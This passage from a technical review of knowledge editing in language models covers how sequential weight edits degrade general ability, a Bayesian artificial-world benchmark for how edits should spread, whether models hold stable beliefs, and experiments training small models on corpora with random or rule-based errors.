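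The shifted values then pass into later layers, whose weights were trained on the original values. Later edits also disturb the values that earlier edits stored, so the model can lose the edited facts as well as the abilities it had before editing.

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure and limit this build-up. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, attribute the harm to excessive changes in the weights, which overfit the model to the edited facts. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the entries of each update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) limits the norm, or overall size, of the update. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* limits the condition number of the edited weight matrix, which measures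 how much the matrix can amplify a small relative change in its input. With this limit, 100 MEMIT edits left performance close to that of the unedited model.

The size of the edits cannot fully explain the loss of general ability. Anand added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, matched in size to the edits in each layer, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 62.75% to 62.50%. The direction of an update must matter too, probably because edits act along directions that the model uses for real subjects.

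### Representation shattering

Even a single edit can disturb how a model represents related things. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three random circular orders. Each fact gave the entity one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of the circles. The trained network's activations reproduced the circles. Activations in Llama-3.1-405B form similar circles for the days of the week and the months.

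The researchers then used ROME to change individual facts. The edits also distorted the representations of other entities, sometimes destroying the ring, and the model became worse at recalling and combining facts. The distortion increased with the distance between the old and new answers on the circle. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering, and they found a similar effect for days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

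Some changes within the edited circle might be legitimate. If B replaces C as A's clockwise neighbour, then A should become B's anticlockwise neighbour, and other positions have to change too. The other two circles are independent of it, so their facts should stay the same. This makes the artificial world useful for distinguishing damage from the correct spread of an edit.

### How AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge

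Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the build-up by restricting the directions in which an edit can act. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. An update Δ leaves the values of these facts unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0, which means that it lies in what they call the null space of K₀. To find this space, they break K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, keep those whose eigenvalues are close to zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and form the projection

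P = ÛÛᵀ.

Replacing Δ with ΔP removes the part of the update that acts on the protected keys, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

Let K₁ hold the keys of the new edits, V₁ their target values, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the change still needed, the update is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The Kₚ term discourages changes to earlier edits but still allows them, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

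The two-number example from ROME, with the key (1, 0) for the Louvre and (0.6, 0.8) for the Musée d'Orsay, shows the benefit of projection and its limit. If only the Orsay's key is protected, projection turns the Louvre's key into (0.64, −0.48). Leaving aside the size penalty, the Orsay now receives none of the Louvre's change instead of 60%. But a subject with the key (0, 1), which the ordinary edit did not affect, now receives −75% of the change. Protecting that key as well would leave no direction in which to make the edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and so have room for many more protected keys, but the same limit applies.

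AlphaEdit protects the values that the edited matrices produce for the sampled keys, but only approximately, because it treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. It doesn't protect keys outside the space that the sample covers. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the model preferred the new object in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. But AlphaEdit's score on similar subjects that should have kept their old object fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

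The projection also protects facts regardless of whether they should change. If the Paris Métro station's key is in the protected sample, an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome will preserve what the model stores about the station, including any outdated link to the museum.

### Longer sequences of edits

Fang and colleagues reported that LLaMA3-8B kept its original performance on six language tasks through 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that stability and continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000, all four models they tested rated the new object more likely than the old one only 48% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end. GPT-J's edit success recovered to 97.8%, but the researchers could not tell whether the recovery was real.

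They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when their scores on the edited facts matched the original paper. The released code caused part of the problem, but fixing it did not make the text coherent again, and the remaining cause is unknown. Anand got worse results with AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, whose MMLU score fell to 27.5% after 1,000 edits. Anand estimated the protected keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have weakened the protection.

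*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) presents MOSE, a method that multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a matrix to them. The multiplication works like a rotation and leaves the weights' norm and condition number unchanged. The paper reports that MOSE preserved LLaMA3-8B's general abilities, while earlier methods reduced them.

MOSE did less well when the edits were long passages instead of single facts. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 500 such edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MOSE, and the model's accuracy on a test of textual inference fell from 81.2% to 4.0%. Within 100 edits, RECT reduced the model's MMLU score from 70.4% to 9.3%, and AnyEdit, which applies AlphaEdit-style updates to successive chunks of text, reduced it to 9.5%.

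Liu and colleagues' own method, ManiEdit, first chooses the places in a passage where an edit should disturb ordinary text least. For a key k, it calculates

leverage(k) = kᵀΣ⁻¹k,

where Σ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. High leverage means that the key is unusual. Making a fixed change r to its value costs at least ‖r‖²/leverage(k), where the cost measures the average disturbance to ordinary text. If Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the key (1, 0) has a leverage of 0.25 and the key (0, 1) a leverage of 1. The same change costs four times as much at the first key.

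ManiEdit penalises changes along the directions that ordinary text uses most, and uses a projection to steer each update away from the keys of earlier edits. AlphaEdit does the reverse, using a projection to protect the original knowledge and a penalty to protect earlier edits. After 500 edits with ManiEdit, MMLU had fallen from 70.4% to 64.9%, while accuracy on the inference test was 81.9%, slightly above its starting level. After 1,000 edits in a longer test on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model still reproduced the edited passages well, but the test did not measure general ability.

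### Confidence after many edits

A model can keep its test scores and still become worse at judging when it is right. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, compared token probabilities with accuracy and found that editing left models underconfident. Anand instead examined 174 facts that nobody had edited. For each one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a passage that either agreed with its remembered answer or gave a different one. Anand measured

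M = log P(passage's alternative) − log P(remembered answer),

and treated a large positive or negative M as high confidence in the choice.

After 1,000 edits by cautious LoRA finetuning, the model's MMLU score was still exactly 62.75%, but M varied 36% less from fact to fact when the passage was false. The error rate among the most confident quarter of its choices rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. This measure tests whether the model is more often right when it is more confident, which matters to a developer who wants it to answer only when it is sure. It does not directly test calibration, because M is not a stated probability of being right.

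The damage also affected ordinary use. When each question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT edits. The test was deliberately hard because every question involved a conflict. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 9.8 to 29.0 after the LoRA edits, even though the MMLU score did not change.

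### Numerical damage and logical contradiction

These losses can occur even when the edited facts don't contradict one another. Random noise contains no facts, yet Anand's strongest noise reduced the MMLU score from 62.75% to 37.25%. Consistent edits can cause the same kind of numerical damage if their updates disturb values that other tasks use. An edit could also leave a contradiction without causing numerical damage, for example if a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome still placed the museum beside the Seine.

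The two problems are harder to separate when a model has had many edits. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit with 1 to 10,000 training examples on models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They found that more examples could make an update contradict the model's other knowledge. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, AlphaEdit was already failing at 5,000 edits, so some of the contradictions in the largest runs may have come from numerical damage.

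Anand partly tested whether the content of the edits matters by shuffling the new objects in one version, so that each subject received an object meant for a different subject. After 100 edits with a more aggressive form of LoRA, the variation in M fell to about half its original level with or without shuffling, so the training procedure seems to have caused that loss. But both versions taught false facts, so the comparison cannot show how much harm comes from contradicting what the model already knows. A better test would compare consistent and contradictory sets of edits with the same number of facts and updates of the same size.

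## An artificial world where the right belief change can be calculated

RippleEdits tested only consequences that a database could supply, but many edits also have other consequences. In their 2024 critique of model editing, Hase and colleagues therefore trained a small model on data from an artificial world, where they could calculate how each edit should change the model's beliefs.

### Edits without agreed consequences

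Suppose a developer edits a model to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or from the same third country, so nobody can say what probability the model should now give to "Obama is American". The philosopher David Lewis proposed handling this problem of many possible worlds by looking for the world most similar to the actual one. But it is unclear whether a world with an American Trudeau is closer to ours than one with a Canadian Obama.

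For some edits, people cannot even list the possible consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, and much of the history of the solar system would need rewriting. Hase and colleagues want editing methods to work on such central beliefs because they are the hardest test of whether people can correct a model. People also agree least about what a correct result would be in these cases.

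The right response to an edit also depends on the model's background beliefs, or what it already treats as true. In a standard example, "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The apple proves the claim if it is the last unseen object and every raven so far has been black, but it is almost no evidence if a billion objects remain unseen. Two reasoners who disagree about how many objects remain can therefore see the same apple and rationally reach different conclusions. Similarly, a surprising answer from an edited model could come from a faulty revision or from an unusual background belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked which of these was the cause.

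Asking people to label the consequences does not remove the difficulty. If biologists classify a new species as a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. If they split into two groups, their average is a probability that neither group accepts. Even simple questions can have several correct answers. CounterFact, the set of false facts used to test ROME, gives "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists 13 professions for him.

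An influential 1985 theory of belief revision, known as AGM after its three authors, requires a reasoner to keep a logically consistent set of beliefs. When new information contradicts the set, the reasoner should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. AGM treats every claim as either believed or not, and philosophers have not agreed on a rule for choosing which beliefs to drop. Bayesian theories use probabilities instead, but they still need starting probabilities and an account of which facts depend on which. In an artificial world, researchers can specify both. Another approach is to describe the changed world in detail, as developers do in synthetic document finetuning.

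### Building the world

Hase and colleagues took entities such as people and places from Wikidata and linked ten relations in five pairs. In each pair, an upstream property makes certain downstream properties more likely. For example, place of birth affects citizenship, and where people studied affects their occupation, so a graduate of a school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. About a fifth of the facts depend on a known upstream property, and a model can only memorise the rest.

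The corpus covers 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects. For each fact, a program wrote ten short sentences and drew the object at random each time, so some sentences named the wrong school or occupation. At least six of the ten named the most probable object. The program then added a million sentences that label claims true or false and 400,000 that use "and", "or" or "not". The corpus has 204 million tokens in total.

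The researchers trained a model with 83 million weights, a scaled-down version of the open model Mistral-7B, on this corpus. After five passes, which took about a day on one graphics processor, the model had memorised more than 90% of the facts.

### Finding the right answer by counting

A separate Bayesian model, fitted to the same corpus, supplies the correct probabilities. It is a Categorical-Dirichlet model: a categorical distribution gives each possible object a probability, and a Dirichlet distribution expresses uncertainty about what those probabilities are. In practice, the calculation amounts to counting. The model starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object and adds the sentences in the corpus. For a subject s, a relation r and an object o,

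P(o | s, r) = (1 + nₒ) / (K + N),

where nₒ is the number of sentences that name o, N is the total number of sentences about this subject and relation, and K is the number of possible objects. For a downstream property such as occupation, the model averages over the schools that the person may have attended:

P(job | person) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school | person).

Suppose there are only three schools, Northfield, Westbrook and Eastgate. Of the ten sentences about Ana's education, seven name Northfield and three name Westbrook. The probability that she attended Northfield is then (1 + 7)/(3 + 10), or about 0.62. Suppose also that 70% of Northfield's graduates are architects and 20% are politicians. The corresponding figures are 10% and 80% for Westbrook, and 40% and 40% for Eastgate.

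Now a developer edits the model to say that Ana attended Westbrook. The Bayesian model treats the edit as just enough extra observations to raise Westbrook's probability to at least 0.95. Here that takes 167 observations, because (1 + 3 + 167)/(3 + 10 + 167) = 0.95.

| Claim about Ana | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Attended Northfield | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Attended Westbrook | 0.31 | 0.95 |
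| Attended Eastgate | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Is an architect | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Is a politician | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Ana's most likely occupation changes from architect to politician, with a probability of 0.77. A language model that still answers "architect" has failed to spread the change, and one that answers "politician" with complete certainty has spread it too far. Giving each edit a definite weight of evidence also fills a gap in earlier benchmarks, which treated every edit as certain and did not specify its source.

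### What the edits changed

The researchers ran 5,000 tests. For each edit, they trained a rank-one LoRA correction to the feed-forward modules for 40 steps on a single sentence, a procedure very similar to ROME. In one test, they changed the university that the writer Grace Stone Coates attended to San Salvador University. The Bayesian calculation showed that this edit should change her most likely occupation in the artificial world from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not update her occupation.

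The table covers the edits that should change the downstream answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the Bayesian model's most probable answer at that point, before or after the edit. Error is the average distance between the two models' probabilities. The last four rows compare the language model only with itself.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
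| Accuracy on the downstream fact | 97% | 1% |
| Accuracy on the same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Error on the edited fact | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Error on the downstream fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Mismatch between completing a claim and calling it true | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Mismatch for "not" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mismatch for "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Mismatch for "or" | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Accuracy fell from 97% to 1% because the edit changed the correct answers while the model's answers mostly stayed the same, not because the model forgot what it knew. A model whose downstream answers did not change at all would have scored at most 3% after the edit, because it could be right only where it had been wrong before. Scores for other subjects barely changed, so the edits did little of the damage that ROME caused in the RippleEdits tests. Over all 5,000 tests, downstream accuracy fell only from 93%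 to 76%. About half of the edits in those tests repeated what the corpus already stated, and many others left the most probable downstream answer unchanged.

The true/false row comes closest to a direct contradiction. It compares the probability of "Westbrook" after "Ana educated at" with the probability of "True" after the full claim that Ana attended Westbrook. The two should be equal, but they differed by 0.38 on average before editing. The edit raised the probability of "Westbrook" much more than that of "True", which widened the gap by 0.15. When Hase and colleagues used edits to correct facts that the model had failed to learn in pretraining, the gap grew from 0.33 to 0.54. Those edits agreed with the corpus, so conflict with the training data cannot be the only reason the gap widens.

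### Model size, editing method and the choice of standard

The model never learned what logical connectives mean. It memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", but the probabilities it gave them were far from consistent even before any edit. The flat scores in the last rows of the table therefore don't show that editing preserves logical consistency, because the model had little to begin with. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

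Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-J, with about 70 times as many weights, also failed most multi-step questions after ROME edits in MQuAKE. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) instead attributes the failures to the goal of editing, which is to steer a model's output to a target with the least effort. Adversarial attacks, which make small changes to trick a model, have the same goal. An edit may therefore succeed through a hidden shortcut without the model learning what the new fact means. If so, a larger model might not help.

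An earlier experiment with small models suggests that the training procedure matters a great deal. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained models from scratch on an artificial language that can only state the order of 200 items, such as which of two tennis players is taller. They then introduced one statement that contradicted something every simulated author in the corpus agreed on. Training on that statement alone made the models' probabilities much less coherent. Mixing it with statements of the models' previous beliefs was no better, and violations of transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C) more than quadrupled.

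Self-training worked much better than the rank-one edits, which used only the claim itself as training data. Betz and Richardson put the new statement into a fifth of the prompts from which a model generated its own texts, then trained the model on those texts. The models came to accept the statement fully, and their other probabilities moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with little loss of consistency. The researchers call them "noisy Bayesian agents" at most. They judged each model against its own earlier conditional probabilities, not an outside standard, so the test was in one respect easier than the one with schools and occupations. The result still shows that a small model can spread a change to related claims when its training data include inferences from the new claim.

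The choice of Bayesian model also affects the result. In the artificial world, a person's occupation depends only on the school. The ten sentences about Ana's occupation therefore count as evidence about her school's graduates in general and give her no special tie to architecture. Someone who corrected a real architect's school record would normally leave the occupation alone. A different Bayesian model could also leave it unchanged, since "Ana attended Westbrook" does not logically contradict "Ana is an architect". The 1% score therefore measures a failure to follow this world's statistical rule, which is a weaker fault than holding two claims that cannot both be true.

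It is also unclear whether the language model had learned that rule. A model that has memorised each person's occupation can give it without predicting it from the school. To tell whether the model never learned the rule or learned it but failed to apply it, researchers could give the unedited model a new person's school and ask for the likely occupation.

### Whether a model has one set of beliefs

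All these tests assume that a model has a set of beliefs that an edit can revise. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that language models are better understood as simulating the many people who wrote their training text. On this view, beliefs belong only to the speaker whom the model is simulating, and an edit such as "The Louvre is in Rome" does not specify whose belief should change. If the edited model then wrote "Rome" in a travel guide and "Paris" in a French student's diary, it would not be inconsistent, because it would be simulating two speakers with different beliefs.

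Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested how disagreement among authors affects a model. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors and trained one model on each group's texts. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the 200 items. Where most authors had expressed a view, the model's probability for a statement was close to the share of authors who agreed with it. Some models violated up to one in five transitivity constraints, and models tended to violate more when the authors' combined votes also violated more.

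Three authors are enough to show how this happens. The first ranks the players A, B, C from tallest to shortest, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three say A is taller than B, two say B is taller than C, and two say C is taller than A. Each author is consistent, but the majority views form a circle. Betz and Richardson report a similar circle in XLM-Roberta, an ordinary pretrained model, which placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

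A model that gives each of the three claims a probability of 2/3 is probabilistically coherent, because an equal mixture of the three rankings produces those numbers. It contradicts itself only if we treat every claim with a probability above one half as a belief. Betz and Richardson's measure counts this case as a violation, so some of the violations they found may be compatible with the laws of probability. Averaging over speakers can explain circular answers of this kind, but not why a model would give a claim and its negation probabilities that sum to more than 1 in the same context.

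The philosopher Hofweber and colleagues, including Hase, offer the best reply to the simulator view. Pretraining may reward imitation of many speakers, but post-training rewards an assistant for true and consistent statements. They argue that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own, which can be rational or irrational. Hase and colleagues add that nobody knows how far post-training has replaced imitation. A failed edit could therefore be due to the editing method, the model's inability to stay consistent, or its imitation of different authors.

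The artificial world partly separates these explanations. Its program drew the errors in the corpus at random, without assigning them to different authors, so the model had no speakers with distinct views to imitate. The simulator view therefore explains the failed edits there poorly. Hofweber and colleagues' reply doesn't apply either, because the model had no post-training.

Assistants still behave as if they lack a single stable set of beliefs. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, researchers had models secretly choose a target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, and the target their answers implied changed from turn to turn. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, answers given in separate chats broke the rule in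 more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, so the models could evidently apply the rules when they could see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate chats share no representation that would keep the answers consistent.

Inconsistency across chats does not prove that a model has no beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not form a valid probability distribution. Andrews and Sarkar more cautiously say that their betting measure applies to a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs at all. But whether or not a model has beliefs in the human sense, a developer who changes a fact needs the model to use the new fact in every chat, including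 those where nobody mentions the change.

### Bayesian tests on larger models

Several newer studies compare larger models with a Bayesian standard, but they supply evidence in the prompt instead of editing facts in the weights. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained models from five families, with up to 15 billion weights. They gave each model a piece of evidence, such as a remark about someone's taste in novels, and measured how far its odds between two authors moved. They compared this shift with the one Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own probabilities. The correlation between the two was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Every model changed its odds too little, and even that Qwen model made only about half the required change on average.

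Models update their probabilities much more accurately when they reason before answering. In another test, Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes and laboratory experiments, gave models the exact probabilities that linked them, and asked for updated probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer open models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian reasoner at identifying the class. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up simulation results, but it came close to the right answer once it could run code.

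A model that follows Bayes' rule can still give wrong answers, because the rule only updates the probabilities the model already has. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that some ways of giving models evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led to updates that looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong. An edited model could likewise start from inaccurate probabilities, update them correctly, and still reach false conclusions.

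Ordinary training may not teach a model to revise its beliefs, but finetuning can target that skill. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models finetuned this way for one task. Over five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. Before finetuning, Gemma-2 9B performed near the one-in-three rate of guessing. After finetuning on the recommendations of a Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong but reflected the evidence so far, it agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. Finetuning on the user's true choices instead produced 69% agreement. Probes also recovered the assistant's probabilities more accurately from the model trained on its recommendations than from the one trained on the user's choices. Finetuning can therefore teach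 a model to update on evidence in a prompt, but the experiment did not test whether the model would revise related facts after an edit to its weights.

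## Training from scratch on corpora that contradict themselves

Weight edits and finetuning change a model that has already learned its facts. When a developer instead rewrites part of a corpus before training, the model learns the old and new claims together. If half the documents about the Louvre place it in Rome and half in Paris, next-token prediction does not directly favour either answer. The model might still favour Paris if the true documents were easier to learn from than the false ones.

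Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this with mathematics, where a program can check every answer. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equations and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. This is the closest laboratory model of a half-rewritten corpus. Krestnikov trained small GPT-2-style models on it from scratch, ranging from 3.5 million to 86 million weights.

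### Random errors and coherent errors

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15. A random error, such as a slip in the last step that gives 2x + 11, is drawn independently each time. A coherent error comes from one false rule applied throughout the wrong half of the corpus. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the bracket expands to 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

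A deliberate rewrite usually produces coherent errors because it makes the same change in every document it alters, such as moving the Louvre to Rome. Random errors would put the Louvre in Rome in one document, Vienna in another and Lagos in a third.

Krestnikov expected models to treat the two kinds of error differently because prediction is closely related to compression. A program that can predict what comes next in a text can store the text in less space. It can store a rule once and reuse it, but must store unrelated mistakes one by one. On this reasoning, random errors should be at a disadvantage against correct mathematics, but a false rule as simple as the true one should not.

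### Measuring a preference for the correct answer

One test is whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. This works when the errors follow a coherent rule, which allows only one wrong answer to each problem, but it is misleading when the errors are random.

Suppose half of a corpus's answers to a problem are correct and the other half are split equally among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and each wrong answer 0.05. Compared with any single wrong answer, the correct one has 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or 91%, of their combined probability, so it is more probable in every comparison. But the model has no bias toward correct answers, because it gives wrong answers half of the total probability, the same share they have in the corpus. Even if a model gave the correct answer 0.20 and each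 wrong answer 0.08, the correct answer would be more probable in every such comparison.

Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the program could have generated for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)),

where the sum covers the whole list. The first model in the example has a share of 50% and the second a share of 20%. Since half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, a share of 50% means no preference.

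The table gives the results for random errors on both measures, in percent.

| Model size | Share held by the correct answer | Comparisons won against a single error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 72 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87 |

The comparisons suggest a strong preference for truth at every size, but the correct answer's share exceeds 50% only in the largest model. When the false answers followed a coherent rule, that model's share was about 49%, so it hardly distinguished true mathematics from false.

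The smallest models had not learned the mathematics well enough for their low shares to show a preference for errors. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, a model with 3.5 million weights still put 36% of the measured probability on wrong answers, compared with 0.3% for a model with 86 million.

Krestnikov repeated the test on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The model with 86 million weights preferred the correct answer in 59.4% of cases when the errors were random and 50.1% when they followed a coherent rule. With random errors, the preference already appeared at 12 million weights, at 57.6%. The two corpora gave similar results for the largest model, but the preference emerged at different model sizes.

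A model that minimised its loss perfectly would match the frequencies in the corpus and score 50% in both conditions, so the extra nine points must come from how a limited model learns. Compression is one plausible explanation, but Krestnikov presents it as an interpretation and did not measure it directly.

The difference was larger in the models' written answers, which are what a user sees, than in their probabilities. Among models with 86 million weights, those trained with random errors answered 52.8% of problems correctly, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a coherent rule. Neither group solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems, which lowered both scores. On factorisation, the scores were 70.4% and 38.3%.

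Part of this gap can arise without any preference for truth, because these models always wrote the most probable continuation. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the correct answer. If the remaining 0.60 is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the model writes the correct one, but if a single wrong answer holds all 0.60, the model writes that instead. Scattered errors can therefore do less harm to a model's answers than the same number of consistent ones.

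### Errors that a model can predict

Another experiment kept the same set of possible wrong answers but changed how the program chose among them. For a multiplication problem, the program added one of ten fixed numbers to the true product. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which one it added. For example, 23 × 14 is 322, and if the digit 3 means "add 7", the corpus gives 329. A model can learn this pattern even though the errors look varied. In harder versions, the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, or on all the numbers in the problem.

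Krestnikov ran this test on larger models with the more recent Qwen3 design. The table shows the correct answer's share in percent.

| How the program chose the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By one false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
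| By the sum of two digits | 48.6 | 49.2 | – | – | – |
| By all the numbers, which no model learned | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |

The correct answer's share was highest when the model could not predict the error. It dropped to about 43% when one digit determined the error, and the pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion weights. So varying the errors is not enough to keep the share high, because the model may be able to learn which error comes next.

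A share of 43% does not show that the models preferred the false system, because they may only have been less sure of the correct answer. At 474 million weights, the correct answer still had a share of 65.1% when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. The rest of the false probability was on other errors from the list. The corpora in the first and third rows also contained different problems, and Krestnikov notes that the models may not have learned the arithmetic equally well from each.

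Another test addresses contradictory knowledge more directly, using a corpus whose false rules made every addition one too high and every subtraction two too low. These rules contradict each other, because adding a number and then subtracting it gives one less than the starting value. The smallest model still favoured the correct answer in only 49.0% of comparisons. Each false rule was easy to predict on its own, and the conflict between them didn't make either harder to predict. In these experiments, a "coherent" error is one that follows a rule, and the resulting false claims can contradict one another.

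When Krestnikov added steps to the coherent-error problems to check a result against another type of problem, the correct answer won 70.9% of comparisons in the smallest model, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% in the largest, up from 51.4%. This suggests that models favor a false rule less when the same document also contains its consequences. But Krestnikov measured only comparisons with a single error, not the share, so some of the gain may be overstated in the way described above.

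### What survived from the first version

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, relied on comparing the correct answer with a single error. Krestnikov has since withdrawn three of its claims. The first was that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system becomes more complex. When the number of false rules rose from one to ten, the correct answer went from winning 46.6% of comparisons to winning 88.3%, but its share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. It won more comparisons because the extra rules divided the false probability among more answers. The second claim was that coherent errors push models below chance, but that result came from the false solutions being slightly shorter. The third was that the preference for truth exists at every model size.

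Models usually fail to filter out a consistent false rule, but there is at least one exception. One experiment varied how many numbers a false rule had to store, and the simplest rule stored only one. A model with 86 million weights preferred the correct answer to this rule's answer 55.6% of the time, and smaller models preferred the correct answer more often. The rule was as predictable as the others, and Krestnikov does not know why models disfavoured it.

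The evidence has other limits. One person designed, ran and analysed all the experiments, most of which concern formal mathematics. The largest models were small by current standards and saw less than half of their corpus. Model design may also matter, because a GPT-2-style model with 413 million weights had a share of 51.2% against random errors, while a Qwen3-style model of almost the same size had 56.8%. Krestnikov published the code and the results of each run but deleted the weights of 335 of the more than 500 trained models, so other researchers cannot examine those models, although they can repeat the runs.

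### Changing names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tried the experiment on ordinary text by changing the names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, each name was replaced with the same name throughout, so every "France" became "Japan". In the random version, each mention received its own replacement, so France could become Japan in one sentence and Peru in the next. The models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons after coherent replacement and in 70% to 72% after random replacement.

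Only the coherent result can be interpreted. Each paragraph in that version had one false counterpart, so a model with no bias toward the truth would rate the original as more probable about half the time. A typical paragraph in the random version had eight names to replace. Even ten candidates per name would allow 100 million false paragraphs, and a model that copied the corpus frequencies would give each of them a tiny probability. It would therefore rate the original as more probable in almost every comparison, even with no bias toward the truth, so the 70% result for the random version is not evidence of such a bias.

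Paragraphs with a single name did not solve the problem, because each still had about 2,800 possible replacements. Even a model trained on unaltered text put only 5.6% of the measured probability on the correct name.

The coherent result is more relevant to a developer who edits training data to move the Louvre, and it gives no evidence that models filter out a consistent change of names. But these models were trained on only about 20,000 paragraphs, so they knew little else about France or Japan that the new names could contradict. A model trained on a full web corpus would see far more conflicting information, and the experiment cannot show how it would respond.

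### When the rewrite covers only part of the corpus

A real rewrite rarely changes exactly half of the relevant documents. Krestnikov varied the proportion for coherent errors, but only with the smallest model, which had 3.5 million weights.

| Share of the corpus that follows the false rule | Comparisons in which the model favoured the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
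| 80% | 90.4% |

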